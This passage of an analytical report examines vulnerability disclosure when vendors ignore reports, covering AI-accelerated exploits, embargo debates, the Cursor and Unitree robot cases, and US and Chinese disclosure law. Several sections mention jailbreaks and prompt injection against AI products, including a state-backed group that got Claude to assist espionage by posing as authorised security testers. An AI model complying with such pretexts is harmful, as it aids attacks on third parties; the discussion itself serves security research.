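Microsoft calls uncoordinated releases of exploit code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". That position is reasonable for a company that responds to reports, but it gives no guidance to someone who reports a flaw and never gets a reply, because there is nobody to coordinate with. Microsoft also wrote that it welcomes reports from anyone, regardless of past dealings, although it had disabled this researcher's account on its reporting portal, according to SecurityWeek. Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's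 first bug bounty programme, thinks that keeping flaws secret is far worse than publishing them without warning, and that threats from developers push researchers towards secrecy.

### Eleven reports of one flaw

If finders now often discover the same flaws at the same time, silence protects users less than it used to. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in April 2026 that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asks how many others found it and kept quiet, since the number of reports doesn't include people who had a reason not to report it.

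This is one striking case, and nobody knows how many of the eleven used AI. Maintainers of open-source projects have broader experience. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated on the oss-security mailing list that people report maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*; an LLM is a large language model). In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, described different groups reporting the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

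These figures are not directly comparable with those in the older studies. Bagnall gave no time limit, for example, and more people look for flaws in a busy project than in an obscure one. A small AI product might have a flaw that only one person has ever looked for. Antiproof and Orca Security both found the same SGLang flaw in March, so rediscovery does happen in AI software, at least in a widely used project.

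AI also shortens the time between learning of a flaw and exploiting it. After the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released security patches, Anand gave the changes to a language model and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. The Decoder notes that this used to take experienced specialists days. Anand's exploit only knocked a test application offline, and he has more than a decade of experience to guide the model with. Still, users who wait a week to install a patch can no longer assume that attackers will take that long to exploit the flaw.

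If an AI model can write the exploit from a technical explanation, withholding the code gives users perhaps a few more hours, which weakens one of the arguments for publishing only the explanation. A finder might decide to release both, but it is at least as reasonable to decide that the explanation is now too dangerous to publish without a fix, and to publish only a warning. A warning that names the product and the precaution users should take gives a model much less information for writing an exploit.

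### Whether embargoes still protect users

The discussion in which Bagnall and Greg KH took part began on 28 April 2026. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could find the flaws an AI model had found, and to give up on embargoes for them.

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) would refuse an embargo and write the patch in public, because a criminal may have used the same tool and found the same flaw. He also thinks secrecy slows repairs. Stanley (2026) reported that in his own projects, coordinators were struggling with so many private reports that more were leaking by accident, and some developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help with the fix. Handling a report in the open would let the wider community help.

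Tarreau (2026), a long-standing Linux kernel maintainer, argues that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while everyone waits. He merges fixes straight away and leaves unneeded details out of the public description. Yves-Alexis Perez (2026) of Debian, which packages open-source software for others to install, replied that when developers disguise a security fix as routine work, distributors sometimes miss it and their users don't get the repair.

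Others argued that embargoes still protect users, Bagnall most persuasively. He said that AI can turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit so quickly that everyone who ships the software needs to release the fix at the same moment, which they can only arrange in private. Otherwise, attackers can use the first patch to work out how to attack customers of the vendors that haven't released theirs. He added that much depends on how people install updates. A desktop program may update itself overnight, while some organisations employ engineers full time to plan the upgrade of a large server system.

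Greg Dahlman (2026) objected to treating all bugs found by AI alike. He saw a big difference between a bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer and one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Only the first kind is easy for a stranger to repeat. He also doubted that dropping embargoes would reduce anyone's workload, since constant public emergencies interrupt maintainers and slow all their repairs.

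Tarreau answers the point about cost by arguing that a determined attacker can run a small model several times and help it look further, so a bigger model only finds the flaw sooner. Which side is right probably depends on the flaw, and a finder can get some idea from how much effort the discovery took. If a free model found the flaw on the first attempt, there is little reason to keep it secret for months.

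Stanley passed on further arguments from colleagues who favoured embargoes. Some business contracts forbid AI companies to learn from what customers type, and new data takes around six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo. These arguments address the fear that a model will absorb a secret and repeat it to somebody else, but not the possibility that another person's model will find the flaw unaided. Stanley ended up close to the middle, planning to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public AI services while an embargo is in force.

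The Linux kernel project has largely given up on secrecy for bugs found with AI, but it still asks reporters to withhold working attacks. Its *Security bugs* document tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers them "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported. But the same document asks reporters not to post a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. It asks them to mention only that one exists and to send it privately if a maintainer requests it.

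When a bug is not public, the Linux kernel project prefers to release a fix as soon as it is ready. If the reporter or an affected party asks for a delay, it may wait up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Even a short embargo can fail. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors on a five-day embargo for a flaw that gave attackers full control of a machine. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published theirs, according to The Decoder. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

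Nearly all of this debate assumes a maintainer who is working on a fix. When the developer doesn't respond, Bagnall's argument for an embargo is much weaker, because there is no patch to release alongside the details. Secrecy then offers only the hope that criminals won't find the flaw. Bachmeyer's argument for openness is also weaker. The public can repair open-source software, as CERT/CC appears to have done for SGLang, but it can't repair a closed product, and publishing the details of a flaw in one may only enable more people to attack it.

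### AI products and published jailbreaks

Very little of this evidence concerns attacks on AI products. Nightmare Eclipse mostly attacked Windows and security software, and the other flaws were in a shop, a web tool, a file server and the Linux kernel. Where AI is involved, it is mostly as a tool for finding and exploiting bugs. The results should apply reasonably well to ordinary software around a model, such as SGLang. They are a weaker guide to prompt injection, because some products can't be fully repaired. A model file that people have already downloaded is closer to the cases in the table that had no fix.

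Published attacks on AI products, such as those on the Cursor code editor and Unitree's robots, are too few to supply an attack rate.

Jailbreaks barely fit the formula because the chatbot's users are not the victims. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and the people in danger can't protect themselves by changing a setting. The harm depends on how many people want to do something dangerous, how many of them would get essential help from the jailbreak, and how often they would succeed. Nobody knows any of these numbers with confidence.

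Some evidence suggests that published jailbreaks stay useful. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from forums and websites and found that some had circulated for months and still worked on leading chatbots of the time. This shows that there is a supply of jailbreaks and an audience for them, but most people who copy one may only want a rude joke or a violent story.

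Criminals and spies do get around safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic described a state-backed group that had used its model Claude for espionage by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic did not trace the trick to a published jailbreak, and an attacker could easily think of pretending to be authorised without help, so a case like this provides little evidence about what publication adds.

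Developers are in the best position to find out how publishing a jailbreak affects its use. A company that runs its own chatbot could search its records from before and after a jailbreak was posted online, and compare how many accounts tried it and what they asked for. It could publish the totals without revealing the prompt or anyone's conversations. The person who found the jailbreak can't search those records, so a developer who ignores their report is also withholding the best evidence on whether publishing it would be dangerous.

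## Two published exploits: the Cursor code editor and Unitree robots

In July 2026 the security company Mindgard published an attack on Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In September 2025 two researchers had published an attack on walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Mindgard and the two researchers had each reported the flaw privately first and spent months trying to get it fixed. Both flaws were in ordinary software around the AI, so the companies could in principle remove them with an update.

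### Cursor: seven months from report to publication

When a Windows user opened a project folder that contained a certain kind of malicious program, Cursor ran the program without asking. The attack did not involve an AI model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the program had the same access as the user, including to source code and the keys to cloud accounts. Developers often download projects from strangers, so an attacker only had to publish a project containing such a program and wait for somebody to open it.

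According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026), the company found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor's security address the same day. Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days, so an acknowledgement was due by 22 December. Mindgard sent a reminder on 18 December and still heard nothing. On 13 January it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor, and a commenter named Cursor's chief information security officer.

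The security chief replied two days later. An automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The security chief sent the invitation by hand, and Mindgard resubmitted its report.

By the next day the report had been closed and labelled "out of scope" and "informative", which roughly means useful but needing no action. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report that same day. On 20 January, HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote directly to the security chief on 17 March. Cursor did not answer, and HackerOne could say only that Cursor had not contacted it or Mindgard about a fix.

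Under CERT/CC's test for whether a vendor has stopped responding, Mindgard could have published in late February, six weeks after the security chief's message. It waited until 14 July, 211 days after its first email. On 1 June it told HackerOne that it planned to publish, and HackerOne replied with guidance on disclosure. Mindgard's timeline lists no such warning sent directly to Cursor, although HackerOne may have passed on the one it received. The timeline also lists no contact with an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC.

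Cursor did respond to some other security reports. On 13 February it published an advisory for a related flaw that the security company Novee had reported and Cursor had already fixed. Mindgard asked about its own report three days later and got no reply. On the day Mindgard went public, Cursor published two more advisories about other flaws. A developer can therefore have a working process for security reports and still leave one report unanswered for months.

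### What Mindgard released

Mindgard explained the cause of the flaw in full, demonstrated it by opening the Windows calculator, and included a log of Cursor starting the program. Replacing the calculator with a harmful program would have taken very little skill, so in practice Mindgard had published a working exploit.

Mindgard also told users how to protect themselves. Administrators could set Windows to block the program from running in developers' project folders. Mindgard advised blocking it by name and location rather than by its digital fingerprint, which an attacker can easily change. Other users could make sure to open unfamiliar projects only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards.

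The full explanation gave companies with many developers the blocking rule. A warning without the method could not easily have included that rule, because telling administrators what to block reveals most of the attack. Such a warning could still have included the advice about virtual machines.

This kind of attack was also already known. In 2020 researchers used it, also demonstrated with the calculator, against a tool that stores passwords for developers. In June 2026 the security company Cymulate described similar flaws in several AI coding tools. Someone who had read that work could have guessed that Cursor was worth testing, but Mindgard's post confirmed that it was vulnerable.

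The weakest part of Mindgard's post is its evidence that the flaw was still there. Mindgard had last tested Cursor on 30 April, using version 3.2.16. By 14 July the current version was 3.11, which had come out four days earlier and is newer than 3.2 in Cursor's numbering. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, confirmed to The Hacker News that nobody at the company had tested a newer version than 3.2.16. It seems Mindgard could easily have repeated the test before announcing an unpatched flaw, by opening a folder and watching for the calculator.

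Mindgard sells AI security testing and recommends that kind of testing in its post, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound alarming. For example, the post cites Cursor's total of more than seven million active users without estimating how many of them use Windows. Cursor described the flaw in its own reply, however, so readers don't have to rely on Mindgard's word that it existed. Aaron Portnoy, who wrote the post and called full disclosure "the nuclear option", used to run the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to developers.

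### Cursor's reply

Cursor first responded publicly through a spokesperson, who told the news site Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this" and would get back to Mindgard, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026). On 15 July the company gave a fuller answer on its forum, in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026).

Cursor said it had reviewed the report and decided that it fell outside its bounty programme. Under what it calls a shared responsibility model, customers choose which projects, prompts and tools to bring into the editor, and Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk. Attacks that depend on something malicious already being in the project generally don't qualify. Cursor added that the danger was limited because the flaw affected only Windows, and only when the folder already held a malicious program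 with a specific name in a specific location.

Cursor recommended a setting called Workspace Trust to customers who work with untrusted projects. It opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode that, according to Cursor, stops code in them from running automatically. A company can switch it on for all its employees.

Cursor also admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner". It took responsibility for that and said it was changing its process.

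The idea of shared responsibility has some merit. An editor built to run and change code can't protect users from every bad decision, and a user who connects an unknown tool to an AI agent has accepted some risk. But the idea is harder to apply here, because users can't take responsibility for a decision the software never shows them. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) that developers open unfamiliar projects to inspect them and don't expect that to run anything.

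Mindgard accepted that Cursor may decide which reports earn a reward, but objected that Cursor had treated a rule about payments as an answer to a question about customers' safety. The objection seems right, because a flaw outside the reward programme can still harm the people who use the product.

Mindgard also objected to Workspace Trust as a remedy. According to Cursor's documentation, the setting is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for. Neither Mindgard's original post nor Cursor's reply included a test of whether the setting stopped this attack.

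A separate flaw raises some doubt about relying on such a setting. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described a way for a project to run commands before the user had decided whether to trust it. Cursor fixed that flaw in three days and then closed the report as "informative", so the label does not always mean that the company has refused a fix. A finder who sees it should test the next version before concluding that the flaw remains.

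### When the repair arrived

Cursor fixed the flaw that Mindgard reported, but the date is uncertain. The Hacker News found no patch on 15 July. It had read all 33 of Cursor's security advisories and found none about the flaw, but did not report testing the current version. Press reports later quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying the company had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also placed the fix shortly before Mindgard published.

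That date fits poorly with Cursor's other statements. After 13 July, its spokesperson still described the repair in the present tense, and its forum post of 15 July didn't mention a repair, though the post would have been an obvious place to say the problem was fixed.

In August Cursor updated the forum post to say that the editor no longer looks for programs to run in the folder a user opens, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. *Cursor IDE* (2026), by the release tracker Tech Dev Notes, lists that version as the standard one until 31 July, and an earlier Tech Dev Notes entry lists 3.13.21 as standard on 27 July. Version 3.13.25 therefore reached most users between those dates, about two weeks after publication.

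Both dates could be partly right. Cursor might have finished the fix on 13 July and released it in a later version, or released a partial fix first and completed it in late July. It may also have named 3.13.25 only because it was sure that version contained the fix. If the fix was already in the version available on 14 July, Mindgard's post exposed only people who hadn't updated. If it arrived in late July, every Windows user of Cursor was vulnerable to a published attack for two weeks.

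The lack of a clear statement also caused trouble for at least one customer. *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, explains that the customer's security team had stopped their company from using Cursor when the news broke. The team wanted an official statement that the flaw was gone, but the customer could find only press articles. The customer tested a recent version and found that the attack no longer worked, even with Workspace Trust off, but couldn't tell whether Cursor had changed the software on purpose. Cursor staff eventually confirmed that the change was deliberate and accepted the criticism of Cursor's communication.

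That customer's experience is small but direct evidence that publication leads some users to protect themselves. It also shows how a developer can lose much of the benefit of a fix by not announcing it. Users who had stopped using Cursor had no reliable way to know that they could start again, and those on an old version had less reason to update.

The security company VulnCheck, rather than Cursor, gave the flaw a CVE number on 17 July, three days after publication. VulnCheck's entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE* (2026), rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, an attacker running programs on someone else's machine.) The entry lists the version Mindgard tested but, as of its last update on 28 July, no repaired version. CISA added its own assessment on 17 July, recording a public proof of concept but no attacks.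 It judged that, unlike with the SGLang flaw of April, attackers could not easily automate attacks on this one.

### Did publication cause the repair?

Cursor left the flaw in place for about seven months, then repaired it either the day before Mindgard's post or within about two weeks after it. The timing suggests that the repair and the post were probably related. If Cursor repaired the flaw on 13 July, the day before the post, the post itself can't have caused the repair. The threat of publication might have, because Mindgard had told HackerOne on 1 June that it would publish.

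Cymulate's work is another possible cause. Cymulate published on 4 June and had also reported a similar flaw in Cursor's command-line tool, a version of the product that people use by typing commands. That may have prompted Cursor's engineers to look at the whole group of flaws. The Novee case and the three-day repair show that Cursor sometimes fixes flaws without a public argument, so it is also conceivable that Cursor had just reached Mindgard's report in its queue.

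Outside pressure most likely made Cursor act on a report it had set aside as out of scope. It is much less clear that Mindgard had to publish the method to create that pressure. HackerOne had already reproduced the attack, so Mindgard didn't need the public to test its claim. A post that named Cursor, described the danger, told people to use a virtual machine and listed the seven months of unanswered messages would also have embarrassed the company. We can't know whether as many journalists would have written about it without the picture of calculators filling the screen.

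The effects on communication are easier to attribute to publication. Cursor had sent Mindgard nothing since January, but it replied publicly and in detail within a day of the post. The post also led to the CVE number, the admission about the handling of the report and the August statement.

### How other makers of coding tools responded

Cymulate reported much the same weakness to several developers, so their responses can be compared. The Hacker News summarised how they had responded by 4 June 2026, when Cymulate published its findings.

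| Product | Developer's response | Repaired by 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | Accepted the report and paid a reward, then lowered the severity | No |
| Google's Gemini command-line tool | Agreed that the flaw was valid | No |
| OpenAI's Codex desktop program | Closed the report as "not applicable" | No |
| Cursor's command-line tool | Closed the report as "informative" after eight days | No |

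All four developers replied, but none had a fix ready. OpenAI argued that an attacker who could replace the program must already control the computer. The Hacker News pointed out that Cymulate had reported a different situation, in which the attacker only publishes a project and waits. Cursor said that a flaw has no route of attack if it requires a malicious program in the folder.

The developers responded differently, which is a reason to be careful with the word "unresponsive". GitHub and Google met the usual standards for handling a report, but their users were no safer on 4 June than OpenAI's or Cursor's. Amazon did fix a flaw that Cymulate had found in its Kiro editor and gave it a CVE number, but that was a different kind of flaw that let an AI agent write to files it should have left alone.

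In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, published a much larger collection called the Month of AI Bugs. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts about 15 named products. Most of the products are coding assistants, including Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer. Judging by their titles, twelve posts cover leaks of users' data and five cover attackers running code or commands. Many involve prompt injection. The last post demonstrates an "AI virus" that Rehberger built as a research project.

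Only two of the titles mention a fix, both for a tool called Amp Code. The other 27 may describe flaws that were also fixed, since a title usually names the flaw and leaves out what the developer did about it. The list therefore can't be used to calculate a response rate to compare with Mindgard's experience. It is good evidence, though, that one person could find similar weaknesses across most of the popular coding assistants in a short time.

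### Unitree: a flaw that could spread between robots

Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots that are cheap enough for universities, hobbyists and police forces to buy. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi network, and it let an attacker within range take complete control of the robot. A hijacked robot could then spread the attack to others nearby without further help. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

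Before finding the Bluetooth flaw, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found that an online service for Unitree's Go1 robot dog let anyone see where the robots were and watch through their cameras. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported that Unitree shut down the service but complained that "hackers illegally obtained" a key to it. Unitree also said that the Go2 and its humanoids had a more secure system and did not share the problem, but the Bluetooth flaw was in those newer robots.

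The finders first contacted Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw on 14 May 2025, by email and through a public page for reporting problems with Unitree's code. That date comes from *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice by AHA!, a group of security researchers that issues CVE numbers. AHA! credits Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov with the discovery.

Accounts of what Unitree did next differ. IEEE Spectrum reported that the two sides exchanged messages with little progress until Unitree stopped responding in July. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company told the finders on 20 July that a repair might take years. The finders, quoted in PC Gamer (2025), said Unitree showed "no meaningful engagement" and gave neither an acknowledgement nor a timetable for repairs.

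IEEE Spectrum's account and AHA!'s are consistent if the message of 20 July was the last one. The finders' summary is harder to reconcile with them, because Unitree predicted how long a repair would take, which in some sense acknowledged the report. The finders may not have counted "years" as a timetable. Still, someone who read only their page would think Unitree had said nothing, which would be unfair to the company.

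Whether Unitree stopped replying or kept replying with no plan to repair the robots for years affects how one judges the finders' decision to publish, though perhaps not by much. If Unitree stopped replying after 20 July, the finders could have published under CERT/CC's test from 31 August, but they waited until 20 September, 129 days after the first message. If Unitree kept replying, they still would not have had to wait indefinitely for a repair.

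The finders had already released part of the attack. In July, Makris posted on X the encryption keys that protect the Bluetooth connection, which were the same in all the affected robots. IEEE Spectrum doesn't give the day, so it is unclear whether he did this before or after Unitree's last reply. If he posted them before, Unitree may have seen it as a breach of a private process that was still going on.

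On 20 September Makris and Finisterre published the full details with a working exploit. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit for a commercial humanoid robot. The released exploit only restarted the robot, but Makris explained that an attacker with the same access could do much worse, such as secretly copying data and preventing the owner from installing updates. Like Mindgard's calculator, the restart was easy to replace with something harmful, and even a restart may not be entirely harmless if a heavy robot is walking at the time.

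The finders had tried to privately warn at least one user, Nottinghamshire Police in the United Kingdom, which had begun testing a Go2. Makris said that he would have told the force about the flaw before going public, but it ignored him. A deployer, like a developer, may not respond to a private warning.

Owners could do little to protect themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics and had no part in releasing the exploit, advised them to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that to secure the robot properly "you need to hack the robot", which most owners can't do. AHA! noted that people reportedly use these robots in bomb disposal and hostage situations, where losing control of one could get people killed.

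### What Unitree did after the release

IEEE Spectrum covered the exploit within days, and AHA!'s timeline records that members of the US Congress had noticed it by 25 September. On 26 September MITRE published CVE numbers for three related flaws and AHA! published a fourth. On 29 September Unitree said on LinkedIn that it had "become aware" that users had found vulnerabilities, had started work immediately and had finished most of the repairs, which would reach customers soon.

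The statement did not mention that Makris and Finisterre had written to the company in May. On 7 October AHA! checked Unitree's recent updates and found that they did not remove the flaw described in its notice, so owners were still exposed 17 days after the exploit came out. Unitree had promised eight days earlier only that repairs would arrive "in the near future", so the check does not prove that it broke its promise.

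Publication brought a public answer in nine days, after months of private messages had produced almost nothing, but it did not bring a repair in the period anyone measured. In the previous section's calculation, the Bluetooth flaw would count as a published exploit with no fix, at least for its first few weeks. There were no reports of criminals using it to attack robots in that time, but a robot's owner might not recognise an attack, and few people were looking for one.

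In early 2026 Makris published another flaw, this one in how Unitree protects the files it uses to update its robots. He had taken it to AHA! on 30 December 2025. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that nobody tried to notify Unitree, because the company had been hostile to such reports in the past. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The immediate danger was limited because there was no publicly known way to install a malicious update on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

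Even so, skipping the private report is hard to defend. An email takes a few minutes, and a two-week deadline would have been little trouble for the finders. Past silence is a good reason to expect more, but Unitree had said in September that it was repairing its robots, and a new report would have tested that claim. Without one, nobody can say that the company failed to respond.

A later case suggests that Unitree was willing to fix at least some flaws. On 27 August 2026 the researcher Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, as reported in The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). According to Laflamme, Unitree had already closed the most dangerous route in July. Until then, the company's online service did not properly check who owned each robot, so an attacker could reach other people's G1 robots.

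Unitree had not named a version of the robot's own software that fixed the two flaws, so owners didn't know which update to wait for. One of the attacks started over Bluetooth, and Makris and Finisterre had shown the dangers of that connection almost a year earlier.

Unitree may have made the July 2026 repair because that flaw was easier to fix than the Bluetooth flaw. The repaired flaw was in an online service, like the Go1 flaw before it, while the Bluetooth flaw was in software on each robot. Unitree has to rewrite that software, test it on several models and deliver it to machines that may seldom be online. The 2025 exploit may have taught the company to take reports more seriously, but the easier fix is a simpler explanation, and Unitree may have been no more cooperative in 2026 than before.

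### Comparing the two releases

| | Cursor | Unitree, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Email, LinkedIn, HackerOne and the security chief | Email and a public page for reporting problems |
| Time from report to publication | 211 days | 129 days |
| Developer's last known reply before publication | 15 January 2026, six months earlier | July 2025, about two months earlier |
| Detail released | Full explanation and a demonstration that opened the calculator | Full explanation and an exploit that restarted the robot |
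| Protection for users | Blocking rule or virtual machine | Bluetooth off and isolated Wi-Fi, on an outside expert's advice |
| Developer's public answer | Within a day | After nine days |
| Repair | By late July 2026, possibly on 13 July | None found on 7 October 2025 |

Mindgard had the better case for publishing. It had tried more routes, had waited longer and could offer most users a precaution that worked. Cursor also updates its editor every few days, so a fix could reach users quickly once the company decided to make one.

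Publishing the Unitree exploit was riskier. The attack could spread by itself, owners had no complete way to protect themselves, and the company had warned that a fix might take years. This made it urgent to warn people but also more dangerous to publish the method. Makris and Finisterre could instead have named the models, shown a video of a robot restarting on command and told owners to turn off Bluetooth. Researchers at a university or a company such as Alias Robotics could have confirmed the attack privately.

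The finders might answer that they had tried softer methods and that Unitree had dismissed them. The keys were also already public by September, so a skilled attacker had a head start whatever the finders did. But most of the attention they got came from the idea of robots infecting one another, which a video would have conveyed about as well as the code.

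## Laws on sending and publishing exploits across borders

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in an AI-powered home robot that is made by a company in China and sold in Germany. American export law covers what the researcher may send to China. Chinese law determines what the company must do with the report, and European law also gives the company some duties because the robot is sold in Germany. If the company never answers and the researcher publishes, the researcher's legal risk comes mostly from American law, although a court elsewhere may also get involved.

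### Sending the report: export controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, restricts exports of civilian products and know-how that also have military uses. In 2021 it issued a rule on hacking tools. BIS said the rule carried out 2017 decisions by the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that keep common lists of sensitive exports. Other members apply the same lists through their own laws.

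The rule controls tools that generate, deliver or command "intrusion software", and know-how for developing it. Intrusion software is roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that the rule does not control exploits themselves, even though they seem to fit that description. Exploits built for military attacks may fall under separate arms rules.

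The know-how is exempt when someone shares it for "vulnerability disclosure". BIS defines this as reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The researcher can therefore send the robot company an exploit and explain how it works. BIS states that such a private report to a vendor outside the United States needs no authorisation, even when nobody intends to publish it.

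Under BIS's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, whether a finder needs a licence to send a controlled tool abroad depends on the recipient's country and on whether the recipient is part of a government. China is in the country groups that face the tightest limits short of an embargo. A finder may still send a controlled tool to a private company there for vulnerability disclosure, but needs a licence to send it to a government body, even for the same purpose. "Government" includes state-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf.

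BIS states in its FAQs, in general terms, that disclosure to these governments needs a licence, which seems to contradict the exemption for know-how. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that the exemption takes know-how off the control list when someone shares it for disclosure, even if the recipient is a government. The licence requirement applies to whatever is still on the list, which in practice means the tools.

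| What the finder sends | To a private company in China | To a Chinese ministry | Published for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Know-how for building the exploit | No licence if the purpose is to fix the flaw | No licence if the ministry is helping to get it fixed | No licence |
| A tool that delivers or controls exploits | No licence if the purpose is to fix the flaw | Licence needed | No licence |

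The last column follows from a general exemption in American export rules for publicly available software and know-how. A researcher who needs a licence to send a tool privately to a ministry in Beijing could therefore post it on a public website without one, even though the ministry and every criminal group could then download it.

This result should seldom affect someone reporting a flaw in an AI product, because the developer needs the exploit and an explanation, but rarely a tool for running attacks. A more likely problem is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that Americans generally may not supply without a licence. The restriction usually covers even ordinary unpublished software and know-how. BIS added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, in January 2025. It listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, then issued a temporary licence that, among other things,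 let people report vulnerabilities to Huawei. An American who finds a flaw in a listed company's product should check the company's entry before sending unpublished code, or first describe the problem without sending the code.

If the developer doesn't respond, the same exemption lets the finder turn to others. BIS's examples of people responsible for fixing flaws include computer emergency teams, bug bounty organisations and the administrators of affected networks, so CERT/CC and HackerOne should both qualify. A journalist in Beijing would not, and the finder might need a licence to send the journalist unpublished instructions for building the exploit. BIS does not control a message that only names the product or tells its owners that somebody may have attacked them, so a warning that leaves out the method is the safest thing to send abroad, both legally and technically.

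The rule does not fit jailbreaks well, because it is hard to see how a prompt would count as a tool for delivering intrusion software. The chatbot's answer may be a bigger legal problem than the prompt. If the answer contains accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon, separate controls on weapons technology may apply, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure does not extend to those controls.

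### Receiving the report: China's rules of 2021

On 12 July 2021, China's industry ministry, cyberspace regulator and police ministry issued rules on vulnerabilities in "network products". The rules took effect on 1 September that year. In *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (2021), the lawyers 段 and 解 list three groups that the rules bind: companies that provide hardware or software, companies that operate networks, and people or organisations that find, collect or publish vulnerabilities. Foreign companies operating in China must also comply, according to B2B Cyber Security's *China Unternehmen müssen Schwachstellen melden Hacker warten bereits*.

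The robot company would have to pass the researcher's report to the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's article-by-article summary of the rules, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The duty applies even if the company has no fix and nobody has attacked the product. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still describes the two-day deadline and says it also applies to network operators.

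Summaries of China's rules disagree about whether people who find vulnerabilities must also report them to the government. Schneier's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that anyone in China who finds one must do so, and Lawfare's introduction to a podcast on the subject applies the 48-hour deadline to researchers. The Record's summary applies it to vendors. Article 6 encourages but does not require everyone else to report vulnerabilities to the product's provider, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* notes.

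Chinese companies may have good reason to follow the stricter reading anyway. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library, to the American foundation that maintains it. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, and the engineer had done what most disclosure guides recommend. The following month, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

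There is similar confusion about publication. Schneier and The Record both quote a ban on collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information, which would outlaw nearly all security research. In 段 and 解's Chinese summary, the ban covers doing these things *illegally*. Publication can therefore be lawful, but Article 9 attaches conditions that are far stricter than CERT/CC's customs:

- A finder may not publish a vulnerability before the provider has released a fix. To publish earlier, the finder must discuss it with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which then assess the case.
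- Nobody may publish or supply programs made specially for exploiting vulnerabilities to endanger network security.
- Anyone who publishes a vulnerability must publish the fix or protective steps at the same time.
- Nobody may give unpublished vulnerability information to organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's provider.

These conditions leave a finder in China with few options when a developer doesn't respond. Suppose a student in Shanghai reports a flaw in an American coding assistant and gets no reply. The student can write to the company again but is not allowed to send the details to CERT/CC, a foreign organisation that did not make the product. The student can't easily publish early either, because that requires a discussion with the company that isn't answering. The remaining option is to report the flaw to the Chinese ministries.

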